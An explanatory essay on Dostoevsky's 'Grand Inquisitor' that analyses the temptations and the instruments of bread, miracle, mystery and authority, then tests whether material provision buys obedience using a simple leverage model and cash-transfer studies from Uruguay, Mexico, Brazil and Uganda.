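# Miracle, mystery and authority: the Grand Inquisitor's instruments of rule

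## What does the Grand Inquisitor say to Christ?

"The Grand Inquisitor" is a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's last novel, *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). In it, one brother tells another a story in which Christ returns to earth in sixteenth-century Spain. A cardinal of the Inquisition, the Church court that hunted heretics, arrests him and spends part of a night explaining why Christ should have accepted the devil's offers in the wilderness. His explanation amounts to a theory of government. He argues that most people cannot be both free and happy, so rulers who care about their happiness will relieve them of their freedom, using bread, miracle, mystery and authority.

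Many readers meet the chapter on its own because publishers often print it as a short story, which Dostoevsky did not intend. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *The Grand Inquisitor* notes that publishers cut the text in different places, so some versions omit whole paragraphs that others keep. A reader of a shortened text can easily lose track of who is speaking and how seriously he means it. Standard Ebooks' *The Grand Inquisitor* contains the unabridged chapter in Constance Garnett's 1912 English translation.

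### Two brothers in a tavern

The novel concerns a dissolute father, Fyodor Karamazov, his sons, and the father's violent death. Ivan, who tells the story of the Grand Inquisitor, is twenty-three and given to philosophy. His brother Alyosha, who listens, is about four years younger and a novice at a monastery. Two chapters earlier, in *The Brothers Make Friends*, they sit together in a noisy tavern. They hardly know each other, and Ivan wants his brother to know him before he leaves town the next day.

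Ivan tells Alyosha that he accepts God and even believes that a great harmony will heal every wound at the end of time, but that he still refuses the world God made. He explains why in the next chapter, "Rebellion", also in the Standard Ebooks text. Children suffer, and no later harmony can make up for what was done to a tortured child. If the harmony requires that suffering, he will "most respectfully" hand back his ticket to it. He then asks Alyosha whether he would agree to be the architect of a world in which everyone was happy and at peace in the end, if building it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not.

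Ivan had asked whether anyone in the world has the right to forgive such things. Alyosha objects that Christ does, because he gave his own innocent blood for everyone. Ivan says he had been wondering why his brother took so long to bring Christ up, and responds with the story of the Inquisitor.

Ivan calls his story a poem, although it is in prose and he has never written it down. He made it up about a year before and remembered it, and he also calls it "a ridiculous thing". Still, Alyosha can tell from the word "poem" what kind of story to expect, and Ivan begins with a joking literary preface on the old plays and legends that brought saints, angels and God himself on stage. One example is a monastery poem, taken from the Greek, in which the Virgin Mary tours hell and then begs God to pardon everyone there without distinction. Ivan says his own tale would have belonged with these if it had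 appeared in their time.

### The night in Seville

The day before Christ comes to Seville, the Inquisitor, a cardinal almost ninety years old, burns nearly a hundred heretics there in front of the king, the court and the whole population. Ivan describes Christ's coming as a short visit made out of pity, not the Second Coming. Everyone recognises him, though Ivan does not explain why. He gives a blind old man his sight. On the cathedral steps he meets a funeral procession carrying a girl of seven in an open white coffin, and when her mother begs him to, he raises her from the dead.

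The Inquisitor, wearing a coarse old monk's cassock instead of the robes he wore to the burning, watches from a distance as the crowd weeps at Christ's feet. He points, and the crowd makes way for his guards, who arrest Christ. That night the old man comes alone to the cell, carrying a light, and asks his prisoner whether he is really Christ. Without waiting for an answer, he says he will burn him the next day as the worst of heretics.

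Nearly everything after that is the Inquisitor's speech, and the prisoner never says a word. The Inquisitor argues that Christ has no right to add to what he said fifteen centuries ago, because any new revelation would reach people as a miracle and take away the freedom of faith that Christ once valued above everything. Ivan adds that Rome, as he understands its theologians, holds that Christ handed everything over to the Pope and has no need to come back for the time being. When the speech ends, the prisoner kisses the old man on the lips. The Inquisitor keeps to his idea, but he opens the door and tells the prisoner never to return.

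### How far Ivan means it

Alyosha interrupts early on to ask whether the story is a wild fantasy or whether the cardinal has mistaken a stranger for Christ. Ivan tells him to pick whichever he likes. The cardinal is ninety and may be raving after the excitement of the burnings. Ivan cares only that the old man says aloud what he has thought in silence all his life. A reader can therefore leave open who the prisoner is and still have to deal with the argument.

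When the speech ends, Alyosha objects that the poem praises Jesus, though Ivan meant it to blame him. He says it describes the worst of the Catholics and leaves out the Orthodox idea of freedom. He also says that no real Inquisitor was a sorrowing lover of mankind, because the real ones wanted power and earthly gain. Ivan replies with some heat that even one such man among all the greedy ones would be enough for a tragedy, if he had starved himself in the desert to become perfect and then concluded that millions of others never could. Ivan then notices that he sounds like an author who cannot take criticism, and drops the subject.

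Asked whether he sides with the Inquisitor, Ivan laughs and says "it's all nonsense", the senseless poem of a senseless student. He has no intention of joining the Jesuits. But he told the story with real excitement, and a minute later he refuses to give up his formula, "everything is lawful", so this is not a full retraction. In the next chapter, *For Awhile a Very Obscure One*, he is unhappy with himself for reeling off "a rigmarole" after years of silence, and the narrator attributes some of his mood to a young man's annoyance at having expressed himself badly.

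Ivan's views also conflict with those of the Inquisitor he invented. Ivan would not accept universal happiness at the cost of one tortured child, while the Inquisitor burns people by the hundred and says that he rules for the sake of universal happiness. Anyone who reads the speech as Ivan's own programme has to explain how he could hold both positions within an hour.

Dostoevsky is two steps removed from the Inquisitor's speech, and its eloquence is no evidence that he believed it. He was Russian Orthodox, while his Inquisitor is a Roman cardinal. God and the Good Life's *Fyodor Dostoevsky's The Grand Inquisitor*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, describes the chapter as a cutting satire on modern theology and on Roman Catholicism in particular, with criticism that probably extends to parts of the Orthodox Church too. In his letters, Dostoevsky also connects the Inquisitor's doctrine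 with the Russian socialists of his day.

### The three temptations

The Inquisitor bases his whole speech on a short passage in the Gospels. Jesus is hungry after fasting for forty days in the wilderness, and the devil comes to him with three proposals.

In Matthew 4 the devil first appeals to Jesus's hunger, telling him to turn stones into bread if he is the Son of God. Jesus answers that man shall not live by bread alone, but by every word that comes from the mouth of God. Next the devil sets him on a pinnacle of the temple and tells him to throw himself off, since scripture promises that angels will catch him. Jesus answers that scripture also forbids putting God to the test. Finally the devil takes him up a very high mountain, shows him all the kingdoms of the world and their glory, and promises him them all if he will fall down and worship him. Jesus sends him away, saying that scripture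 commands worship of God alone. All three replies come from Deuteronomy, one of the books of Jewish law.

Luke 4 has the same three offers but puts the kingdoms second and the temple last. Luke's devil also says he can offer the kingdoms because power over them is his and he gives it to whomever he likes. The Inquisitor keeps Matthew's order, which suits his argument about government because it ends with the kingdoms.

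The Inquisitor also reads much more into the passage than it openly contains. In the Gospel, the bread would go to one starving man, but in his retelling it would go to mankind, who would then run after Christ "like a flock of sheep, grateful and obedient". He describes the devil as a "wise and dread spirit" who gave good advice. He claims that if the three questions had vanished from the books, all the rulers, priests, philosophers and poets on earth could not have invented anything to equal them, because they foretell the whole later history of humanity. He then draws from them the means by which a Church can rule.

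### The charge against Christ

The Inquisitor complains that Christ rejected every sure way of making people follow him. Christ wanted them to come freely, out of love, with each person deciding for himself what is good and what is evil. The Inquisitor says that only a few can live like that. He cites the vision in the Book of Revelation that counts twelve thousand of the saved from each tribe, and asks what is to become of everyone else. For the millions who are weaker, he argues, freedom of choice is a torment, and they look for someone to choose for them. Christ respected them so highly that he asked too much of them, and so behaved as though he did not love them at all. "We have corrected Thy work," the Inquisitor tells him. He says that the Church, acting in Christ's name, has taken up what Christ refused, that people are glad to be led again, and that Christ's return can only interfere.

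Miracle, mystery and authority are meant to capture people's conscience, which in the speech means their own judgement of right and wrong. Guards and bonfires can make a crowd obey, as the Inquisitor has shown that very day, but he wants people to give up that judgement too. People whose conscience is captive still have scruples, but they bring them to the rulers, along with their most painful secrets, and gladly believe whatever answer they get because it spares them the agony of deciding. The rulers will permit some sins and promise to bear the punishment themselves. They will decide who may live with a wife or a mistress and who may have children, according to how obedient each person has been. The Inquisitor says that people are surer than ever that they are perfectly free, although they have laid their freedom at the Church's feet.

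The Inquisitor says he wants to make people modestly happy. He promises them "the quiet humble happiness of weak creatures". They will work, spend their leisure as if in a child's game, with songs and innocent dancing, and die peacefully in the hope of a heaven that he does not think is waiting for them. The only unhappy people will be the hundred thousand or so rulers who know the truth and bear that knowledge for everyone else. Alyosha doubts that any such ruler ever existed, and the speech gives no outsider a way to check the old man's motives. But the Inquisitor justifies the arrangement by claiming that it is better for the people who live under it, not that God commanded it or that rulers have a natural right to it. He bases this claim on what he takes to be facts about those people. Most of his case fails if most people can bear to choose for themselves, or if those who hand over their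 choices do not end up happy.

### Bread, miracle, mystery and authority

The Inquisitor says that only three powers can conquer the human conscience and hold it captive: miracle, mystery and authority. Earlier in the speech, he describes a separate, fourth instrument, bread, by which he means material provision that a ruler uses to win obedience.

A miracle is a display of power so impressive that people follow whoever performs it. Mystery is a teaching that people must follow without understanding it, even against their own conscience. The Inquisitor also uses "mystery" for the rulers' secret that they have sided with the devil while still speaking in Christ's name. He never defines authority, but the meaning that best fits what he says is a standing claim to obedience that does not depend on giving reasons in each case.

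The Inquisitor says these instruments work because everyone craves someone to worship, someone to keep their conscience for them, and some way of uniting all mankind in "one unanimous and harmonious ant-heap".

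## How do three temptations become instruments of rule?

The Inquisitor speaks of three temptations, three powers and three cravings, but he never matches each temptation to one power and each power to one craving, as readers naturally do. Bread is not among his three powers, mystery has no temptation of its own, and he says that a single offer would have satisfied all the cravings at once.

### The order of the speech

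The Inquisitor starts with the first temptation, to turn stones into bread. In his reading, the devil warned Christ that he was going into the world offering only freedom, which people fear, when he could have fed them. The Inquisitor predicts that learned men will one day announce that there is no crime and no sin, only hunger. People will then pull down Christ's temple and begin another tower of Babel. He expects them to fail because free people can never share bread fairly, and after a thousand years of misery they will beg the Church to feed them. The Church will then complete the tower, "for he finishes the building who feeds them".

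The Inquisitor then says that bread would have met people's craving for someone to worship. They also want everybody else to worship the same thing, which is why they have killed each other over their gods. Nobody can dispute the value of bread, so they would all bow to whoever provided it.

The Inquisitor immediately admits a limit to the power of bread. If somebody else wins a man's conscience, the man will throw away his bread and follow that person, because people need something to live for as well as food. The Inquisitor concedes that Christ was right about this. He therefore needs more than bread to rule, and he goes on to name the three powers over the conscience, all of which he says Christ rejected.

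In the next sentence the Inquisitor turns to the temple, and his whole complaint about the leap concerns miracle. He says that people seek miracles more than they seek God, and that Christ refused to win them over with one, both on the temple and later on the cross.

The Inquisitor introduces mystery a little later, without connecting it to the devil. He has returned to his complaint that only a few strong people can bear freedom. If Christ came only for them, he says, that is a mystery nobody can understand, and the Church has a right to preach a mystery too, one that people must follow blindly.

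The last temptation is the offer of the world's kingdoms. The Inquisitor confesses that the Church has been on the devil's side for eight centuries, since it took from him "Rome and the sword of Caesar". The scene is set in the sixteenth century, so he probably means the Frankish king Pepin's eighth-century grant to the Pope of the lands that became the Papal States. The Inquisitor says that if Christ had accepted this offer, Christ would have given people everything they seek on earth, and he lists the three cravings together for the first time.

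| Temptation | Craving | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Turn stones to bread | Someone to worship | None of the three: bread is a separate instrument |
| Leap from the temple | Someone to keep their conscience (implied) | Miracle |
| Receive all kingdoms | A way to unite all people, and the other two cravings as well | Authority (implied) |
| None | Someone to keep their conscience (implied) | Mystery |

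The entries marked "implied" are based on where the Inquisitor raises each point in his speech. He says that all three powers capture the conscience, so the craving for a keeper of conscience belongs to all of them. The table puts it beside the leap and mystery only because he discusses it in that part of his argument. He does not use the word "authority" when discussing the kingdoms. Worship and unity also overlap, because people want a worship that everyone shares.

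The Inquisitor sums up by asking who can rule people if not the one "who holds their conscience and their bread in his hands". This two-part division describes his theory better than any three-part scheme, because his rulers control the body through bread and the conscience through miracle, mystery and authority. He wants them to have both because, as he admits, a rival who captured the conscience could defeat a ruler who had only bread.

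### Two ways of matching temptations and powers

The usual reading pairs the three temptations, in Matthew's order, with the three powers, in the Inquisitor's order. Turning stones to bread corresponds to miracle, the temple to mystery and the kingdoms to authority. Paul Evdokimov, a Russian Orthodox theologian who worked in France, matched them this way and connected each temptation with one of the monastic vows. The novelist D. H. Lawrence gave a similar account in his 1930 preface to a separate edition of the chapter. He wrote that people demand bread as a miracle from God's hand, then mystery, and then somebody to bow down to, which he identified with authority. In linking worship to authority, Lawrence departs from the Inquisitor, who links it to bread.

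The American critic Philip Rahv (1954), in *The Legend of the Grand Inquisitor*, also merges the two lists. He describes miracle, mystery and authority as the powers with which Satan tempted Christ, and he calls turning stones into bread the miracle that Jesus rejected. He does not say which power corresponds to the temptation at the temple.

This reading has some support because turning a stone into a loaf would obviously be a miracle, and because the Inquisitor introduces the three powers by asking what the devil had offered Christ, which suggests that the devil offered exactly these three things.

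The Inquisitor names the three powers only after he has finished discussing the stones, and he later all but explicitly rules out equating bread with miracle. He says that people under the Church's rule will see clearly that their rulers take the bread the people have made and hand it back "without any miracle". They will still be grateful, more for receiving it from the rulers' hands than for the bread itself. So supplying food does not have to look supernatural to win obedience. The case for matching the temple with mystery is even weaker, because that whole passage is about miracle and he derives mystery from a different problem.

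CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Part 2*, a popular study guide, stays closer to the speech here than Lawrence or Rahv. It describes the bread as security and the leap as a miracle that would have given people something to worship. This fits the temple passage, where the Inquisitor says that people deprived of miracles will worship sorcery and witchcraft instead, although he first connects worship with bread.

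The choice of reading affects how anyone can test the theory. A reader who counts bread as miracle cannot ask whether a dull but reliable supplier of food could command obedience without impressing anybody. Tying mystery to the leap leads readers to look for it in spectacles instead of in what the Church teaches. The better reading therefore matches the temple leap with miracle and the kingdoms with authority, keeps bread separate, and leaves mystery without a temptation. The Russian text shows why the match between the kingdoms and authority is the least certain part of this reading.

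### What the Russian words mean

The Inquisitor's three powers are miracle (*chudo*), mystery (*taina*) and authority (*avtoritet*). Constance Garnett translates *sily*, the plural of an ordinary Russian word for force or strength, as both "powers" and "forces" in the same sentence.

*Chudo* is the usual word for a miracle in the Gospels, but Russians also use it for secular marvels, such as the seven wonders of the world. *Taina* can mean either a mystery or a secret, and the Inquisitor uses it in both senses.

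*Avtoritet* is a borrowed word that goes back to the Latin *auctoritas*. It means the standing that makes others accept what someone says, so it exists only if other people recognise it. As in English, the word can also refer to an expert on a subject. Russian has a different word, *vlast*, for power over people, such as the power of a government, a master or an occupying army. A conquering general has *vlast* over a town even if its people despise him, while a revered teacher may have great *avtoritet* without any *vlast*.

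In the standard Russian Bible, the devil in Luke's Gospel offers Jesus *vlast* over the kingdoms. The King James Version translates this as "power", but several modern English versions use "authority", so English readers may think it exactly matches the Inquisitor's third power. In Russian, the Inquisitor uses a different word from the devil's.

Caesar's sword gives the Church *vlast*, the power to make people obey, but the Inquisitor has said that he wants their consciences. For that, he needs them to believe that the Church is entitled to their obedience, and he never explains how taking the sword produces that belief. Two explanations would fit the speech. He may think that people come to respect whoever rules them all for long enough, or that bread, miracle and mystery create most of the belief and the sword completes it.

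### Where the idea came from

Dostoevsky had used the temptations as political shorthand for years before he wrote the chapter. In *Demons* (1871–72), Shatov reminds his former teacher Stavrogin of his old claim that Rome proclaimed a Christ who gave in to the devil's third temptation. Stavrogin had also said that Rome ruined the Western world by declaring that Christ could not survive on earth without an earthly kingdom. The Inquisitor later confesses most of this when he speaks of Caesar's sword.

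The argument about bread came a few years later. Rahv recounts that Dostoevsky first came up with his formula of "stones turned into bread" in the May 1876 issue of *The Diary of a Writer*, a periodical he wrote himself, while discussing the suicide of a young woman named Pisareva. The daughter of impoverished landowners, she had come to Petersburg to become a midwife. The newspapers had printed her farewell letter, with its exact instructions for her small savings. Dostoevsky took this concern with money as the last echo of the chief prejudice of her life. He wrote that she and her generation believed everyone would be happy if everyone were economically secure, and that crime was only a sickness caused by poverty. The instructions are slight evidence for such a large conclusion, because a dying person who says where her money should go may only be putting her affairs in order.

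In June 1876, Dostoevsky replied to a musician named Alekseev, who had asked about a phrase he had used. He wrote that the devil's temptations brought together three enormous ideas that the world had still not dealt with after eighteen centuries. The stones that the devil asked Christ to turn into bread stood for the social question of Dostoevsky's day. He imagined the devil urging Christ to give people a science or a social order that would provide for them permanently, since hunger and poverty cause most of their vices. Dostoevsky granted that this was hard to answer, but he argued that people who have bread and no spiritual ideal will sink into misery or madness, while people who carry such an ideal within them will become brothers and, by working for one another, will also grow rich. He considered whether Christ might have given people both bread and the ideal, but decided that this would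 leave them no work to do and nothing to sacrifice for each other.

In his 1876 letter, Dostoevsky complained that bread would not be enough to make people good or happy. The devil in the letter proposes a welfare scheme and does not ask for obedience in return. In the novel, the Inquisitor adds that people will give up their freedom to whoever feeds them, which turns a view about poverty into a theory of government.

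Vladimir Solovyov's lectures may have influenced Dostoevsky between the letter and the novel. Solovyov, a friend of Dostoevsky's and a philosopher then in his mid-twenties, gave twelve public lectures on religion in St Petersburg early in 1878, and Dostoevsky attended. Zouboff (1944) translates the lectures in *Godmanhood as the Main Idea of the Philosophy of Vladimir Solovyev* and identifies the unity of all things as the main idea of Solovyov's philosophy. Solovyov distinguishes a unity that holds separate beings together only from the outside, like parts of a mechanism, from an inner unity that comes from love. He similarly contrasts a God who subjects people by force and fear with one whose relation to them is love. The Inquisitor's ant-heap illustrates the outward kind of unity well.

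In the last part of the printed lectures, Solovyov applies the three temptations to the history of the Church. The Roman Church gave in to the temptation of the kingdoms when it tried to bring the world to God by force. Western thinkers then gave in to the temptation of the temple, which Solovyov interprets as pride of mind, when they made human reason the judge of everything. Finally, materialists, who put bodily needs first, gave in to the temptation of bread. This sequence reverses Matthew's order. The Inquisitor's account of history follows much the same order as Solovyov's, from Caesar's sword through an age of free thought and science to hungry people begging for bread.

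This striking resemblance does not show that Dostoevsky took the idea from Solovyov. Nobody can be sure how much of the part about the temptations Dostoevsky heard in 1878, because Solovyov often improvised when he lectured and that part reached print only in 1881, two years after the chapter appeared and some months after Dostoevsky died. Dostoevsky had also linked Rome to the third temptation in *Demons*, years before the lectures, and had written about the stones in 1876. The two men travelled together to the Optina monastery in the summer of 1878, when Dostoevsky was planning the novel, so ideas could have passed either way. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Solovyov may have encouraged him to treat the temptations as a single scheme of history.

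Dostoevsky explained the finished chapter in a letter of 11 June 1879 to Nikolai Lyubimov, an editor of the magazine serialising the novel. He wrote that the modern denier of God sides with the devil and claims that the devil's advice would make people happier than Christ's. Such people say that Christ's law is too hard for the weak, and they offer instead a law of chains and "subjection by means of bread". This is the clearest statement outside the novel that he saw bread as a means of control.

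In this letter Dostoevsky also lists what the denier arrives at, which is bread, the tower of Babel, and the complete overthrow of freedom of conscience. He doesn't mention miracle, mystery or authority. His list is closer to the three cravings, since the Inquisitor connects bread with worship and the tower with unity, and wants rulers to take over the conscience. If Dostoevsky had built the chapter on a neat match between temptations and powers, this letter would have been a natural place to say so.

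### Why he aimed at both Rome and socialism

The Inquisitor is a Catholic cardinal, but he speaks for the Russian socialists of the 1870s, most of whom were atheists. Dostoevsky tells Lyubimov that the chapter is a warning about socialism, "stupid, but terrible", because the young have gone over to it. He says that the tower of Babel stands for the future socialist kingdom, and he calls the socialists "conscious Jesuits and liars" who will not admit that they want to violate people's consciences and reduce mankind to a herd. He considers Ivan, whom he calls "my socialist", more sincere because Ivan admits that he agrees with the Inquisitor's view of mankind.

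Dostoevsky was writing to Lyubimov, an editor of a conservative magazine, about a chapter full of blasphemy, so he had good reason to stress that it served a respectable purpose. But he had made the same connection between Catholicism and socialism in *The Idiot*, which he finished in 1869, long before he needed Lyubimov's approval. In that novel, Prince Myshkin says that the Pope took up an earthly throne and a sword, that this drove people to atheism, and that socialism then grew out of Catholicism as an attempt to replace the faith people had lost. He adds that socialism too wants to unite mankind by force.

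Dostoevsky thought that Rome and the socialists had each decided that most people are too weak for freedom, and that both offered them unity and a full stomach in exchange for it. The Inquisitor treats the socialists as competitors who will start the tower of Babel but fail to finish it, leaving that to the Church. When Dostoevsky read the chapter to students in December 1879, he told them that people who combine Christ's truth with worldly aims end up looking down on mankind as a herd while claiming to love it.

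Rahv thinks this treatment of the socialists is unfair. He traces the slogan "Feed men, and then ask of them virtue!" to Vissarion Belinsky, the radical critic whom Dostoevsky had known as a young man. In one conversation Belinsky readily agreed that Christ would join the socialists if he appeared in their time. According to Rahv, Belinsky was protesting on behalf of hungry and mistreated people against arbitrary power and oppressive institutions. Rahv argues that Dostoevsky ignored this "with typical guile" and turned a political protest into a philosophical question about giving up moral responsibility.

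Rahv has a point. Someone who wants to feed the hungry before lecturing them on virtue need not want to rule them, and Belinsky was attacking the unchecked government that the Inquisitor defends. Dostoevsky's charge applies only to those who would make the food depend on obedience. In his letter to Lyubimov, he does not distinguish them from other socialists. He also says that socialists hide their real ideal, a claim that no socialist could disprove by denying it.

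Rahv also argues that Dostoevsky was wrong to place the Inquisitor so firmly in Rome. He considers the Inquisitor at least as Byzantine as Roman, and says the figure had even more power in Russian history than in the West, "from Ivan the Terrible to Stalin". Rahv was writing a year after Stalin's death, with Soviet communism in mind, but his remark fits the theory, because an Orthodox tsar or an atheist party could use bread, miracle, mystery and authority just as a Pope could.

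### Alyosha's objection

Alyosha associates the Inquisitor with Rome but does not believe that such a man exists even there. Near the end of the chapter in the Standard Ebooks edition, he says that the Jesuits are only an army for conquering the earth, with the Pope as emperor, and that there is no "lofty melancholy" about it. He says their motive is "simple lust of power, of filthy earthly gain, of domination", where the Russian word for power is *vlast*, and that they want something like universal serfdom with themselves as the masters. The novel's first readers would have remembered serfdom, which Russia had abolished only in 1861. The Inquisitor claims an authority that people gladly recognise, but Alyosha thinks he wants to own them.

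Ivan asks whether Father Païssy, a learned monk at Alyosha's monastery, teaches that the whole Catholic movement is nothing but greed. Alyosha admits that Païssy once said something similar to Ivan's view, then hurriedly takes it back. Earlier in the novel Païssy had said that turning the Church into a state was Rome's dream and the devil's third temptation. On this view, the desire for the kingdoms is a mistaken religious ideal that a sincere man could hold.

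Alyosha then guesses that the Inquisitor's whole secret is that he does not believe in God. Ivan agrees at once and says this is why the old man suffers. He argues that one sincere ruler at the head of the movement would be enough to give it its leading idea. A moment later he imagines a secret league of these old men, but he offers no evidence beyond his own conviction.

The Inquisitor promised a hundred thousand suffering rulers, but in defending him Ivan is willing to suppose that nearly all of them rule for their own benefit. The instruments would work just as well for such rulers, because a hungry man obeys whoever has the bread, whatever the motive. But the Inquisitor justifies his rule by the people's happiness, and a ruler who only wants power has no reason to care about that once their obedience is secure. The people have handed over their consciences and do not know the rulers'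 secret, so they would find it very hard to tell which sort of ruler they had.

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a ruler takes Alyosha's side of the argument. In a footnote, Rahv points to the scene in which the prisoner Winston Smith tries to please his torturer, O'Brien, by reciting what he takes to be the Party's justification. Winston says that most people prefer happiness to freedom and that the Party does evil for their good, which is almost exactly the Inquisitor's case. O'Brien punishes him for the answer and tells him that the Party wants power for its own sake.

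## Does bread buy obedience, and would AI abundance?

The Inquisitor gives several reasons why people would obey whoever feeds them, including gratitude and fear. He says that if Christ had turned the stones into bread, people would have followed him thankfully but trembled for ever "lest Thou withdraw Thy hand and deny them Thy bread". People who obey because they fear losing their food can stop once the giver is no longer able to cut them off, while grateful people might go on supporting someone who has nothing left to give. But gratitude depends on what people think of the giver's motives, and someone who suspects the giver of buying his obedience may not feel any.

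The Inquisitor's belief that free people can never share bread explains why they would thank a Church that only hands back what they have made. He says they will remember that without the Church their own bread "turned to stones in their hands". His power therefore comes from controlling the distribution of bread, not producing it. Everyone's bread has to pass through his hands, and people have to believe that they would go hungry if it did not.

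The Inquisitor's belief that free people are incapable of sharing bread is open to challenge. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever suffered a major famine, because elected governments that let people starve lose office. Critics dispute a few cases, and hunger short of famine has persisted for decades in democratic India. Free people often share badly, but voters in many countries tax themselves to pay for pensions and food for people they will never meet.

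If the Inquisitor is right that people will give up bread to follow whoever wins their conscience, bread should affect what they do more than what they believe.

### How much pressure can a provider exert?

Fear is the easiest of the Inquisitor's reasons to quantify. The calculations below are an original illustration, not taken from Dostoevsky or the studies discussed later.

Suppose a ruler gives someone provisions worth B each month. If she lost them, she could still get O, her outside option, from sources such as wages, a garden or relatives. If she disobeys, the ruler finds out and cuts her off with probability p. Obeying puts a burden c on her, which might be effort, danger or shame.

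If she obeys, she ends up with B − c. If she disobeys, she keeps B with probability 1 − p and falls back on O with probability p, which on average gives her B − p(B − O). She does better by obeying when

p(B − O) > c.

The left-hand side measures the ruler's leverage, meaning the largest cost that she would bear to stay in favour.

| Situation | p | B | O | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest provision, good outside option | 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 5 |
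| Rich provision, same outside option | 0.5 | 1,000 | 90 | 455 |
| Rich provision, almost as much available elsewhere | 0.5 | 1,000 | 990 | 5 |
| Modest provision, nothing available elsewhere | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Rich provision that nobody can withdraw | 0 | 1,000 | 90 | 0 |

Abundance makes people easier to control only when it comes from a single source that can withhold it. If nothing else changes, a tenfold increase in provision multiplies the ruler's leverage by 91. The same increase adds no leverage if people could get nearly as much elsewhere, and a ruler who cannot withdraw the provision has no leverage however much he provides.

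The formula also shows how little a calculating ruler needs to give. Suppose that a person loses just under 5 by obeying and p is 0.5. The ruler must give her 100 if she could get 90 elsewhere, but only 10 if she could get nothing. Closing off her alternatives therefore lets the ruler secure her obedience with much less. The ruler could also mislead her about those alternatives, since her choice depends on what she believes O to be. The Inquisitor's subjects, who remember their own bread turning to stones, would put O at almost nothing.

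This illustration treats every unit of income as equally valuable, but an extra 100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. If value rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, the leverage becomes p times the logarithm of B/O. Raising B from 100 to 1,000 then increases leverage about 23-fold instead of 91-fold. A person who receives 100 and could get only 1 elsewhere is under more pressure than one who receives 1,000 and could get 90 elsewhere. Desperation would then matter more than luxury, which is closer to the Inquisitor's picture of hungry people begging the Church to feed them.

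The formula leaves out gratitude altogether. If people obey a provider who cannot punish them, something other than fear must be at work.

### What happened when governments gave people money

Uruguay is a good test of gratitude because its government gave poor households large sums that it could not easily use to threaten them. A left-wing coalition took office in March 2005 after a severe economic crisis and started a temporary programme called PANES. The programme paid about $70 a month, more than half the average applicant household's previous reported income, and most recipients also got a card for buying food. The government predicted each household's income from characteristics such as schooling and housing, and paid those below a cutoff.

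Households just below the cutoff differed very little from those just above it, so comparing them comes close to a randomised experiment. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009) compared 1,942 such households in *Government Transfers and Political Support*. They mainly measured support by asking whether people thought the current government was better or worse than the previous one. Support was about 91 percent among eligible households and 77 percent among the others. The estimated gain ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and from 11 to 13 in the 2011 journal version.

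Fear does not explain this result well. The interviewers said they came from the university, and they asked about politics before they mentioned the programme. A second survey, about three months after the payments ended, still found a gain of 8 to 12 points. By then the recipients' incomes were no higher than those of households just across the cutoff, and the two groups were equally likely to be in the programme that replaced PANES. Some former recipients still had a food card that the others lacked, but when Manacorda and colleagues left them out, a gain of about 8 points remained.

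They suggest that the payments taught recipients something about the government. Poor voters could not be sure which politicians would look after people like them, and a monthly payment was better evidence than a campaign promise. On this account, voters support the government because they expect more help later, rather than out of gratitude for past help. The study cannot separate these two motives, but in either case the payments won favour without a threat. However, recipients only told an interviewer that they preferred the current government, which required no sacrifice, while the Inquisitor asks people to give up their freedom. A small amount of goodwill could produce the Uruguayan result, but it would not be nearly enough to produce the obedience he wants.

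In Mexico, by contrast, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, found that two programmes had no detectable effect on support for the governing party. Both had fixed rules that gave the party no say over who benefited. For the first, a national health insurance scheme, the researchers had sorted areas into 74 matched pairs before the 2006 presidential election and randomly chosen which area in each pair would get the scheme first. For the second, Progresa, which paid poor families on conditions such as school attendance, they compared 320 villages that joined early with 186 that joined later.

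Their Progresa result contradicts an earlier study by Ana De La O, who had found that the programme raised turnout and the governing party's share of the vote. Imai and colleagues traced the difference to errors in her data. Electoral and census officials often used different names for the same village, so matching places by name put some villages in the wrong precinct. Her data placed a town of more than 100,000 people in a precinct whose six villages had at most 82 inhabitants each.

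The Mexican findings are weaker evidence of no effect than they may seem. The later Progresa villages had all joined by the spring of 2000, a few months before the election, so the comparison is between villages that had been members for longer and shorter periods. In one check on the health scheme, the governing party did 0.9 points worse where the scheme operated, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss in votes from the scheme.

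The contrast with Uruguay still makes sense, because Uruguay's new government had created PANES and publicised it heavily, so recipients knew whom to thank. In Mexico, fixed rules and support from all the major parties gave voters little reason to credit anyone in particular. This fits the Inquisitor's view that people's gratitude depends on who gives them the bread.

However, people may know whom to thank and still not reward them with votes. *What you see and what you get* examines a Brazilian housing programme that chose its beneficiaries by lottery. It found that winners did not support the politicians who funded and ran the programme significantly more at the polls than losing entrants did. This is evidence against a simple effect of gratitude, since a house is a much larger gift than a month's groceries, but winners may have credited luck instead of the politicians. Zucco (2010), who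 studied Brazil's cash transfers, concluded that they win votes in the short run but are unlikely to create "a devout following".

### When bread makes people less obedient

Government grants in Uganda seem to have helped the opposition. President Yoweri Museveni's party has governed the country since 1986, partly by distributing favours to supporters. In 2008 the government offered young people in the poorer north grants to start trades such as carpentry and tailoring. They applied in groups, and the government chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random. Members received an average of $382 each, roughly a year's income, in a single payment. Four years later, they were earning 38 percent more than members of the groups not chosen.

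Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017), in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, asked people with and without grants about the 2011 elections. Among those without grants, 88 percent said they had voted for Museveni, and recipients were 4 percentage points less likely to say so. About 7 percent of recipients said they had joined or worked for an opposition party, compared with about 4 percent of those without grants. In local races, the swing away from the ruling party's incumbents was more than 21 points.

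Recipients of the grants expressed no greater liking for the opposition, but they voted and campaigned for it more. Blattman and colleagues suggest that some poor Ugandans already preferred the opposition but needed the ruling party's favours until they had a trade. In the illustration's terms, the grant raised O and the government could not take it back. This explanation also fits the Inquisitor's distinction between bread and conscience, since dependence had affected these people's public behaviour without winning their loyalty.

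The researchers had not set out to study politics, and they relied on people's own reports of how they had voted. Many recipients gave foreign donors some of the credit for the grants. In the 2018 journal version, Blattman and colleagues describe the rise in opposition activity as slight. They list financial independence, confusion about who paid, and group members' influence on one another as possible explanations.

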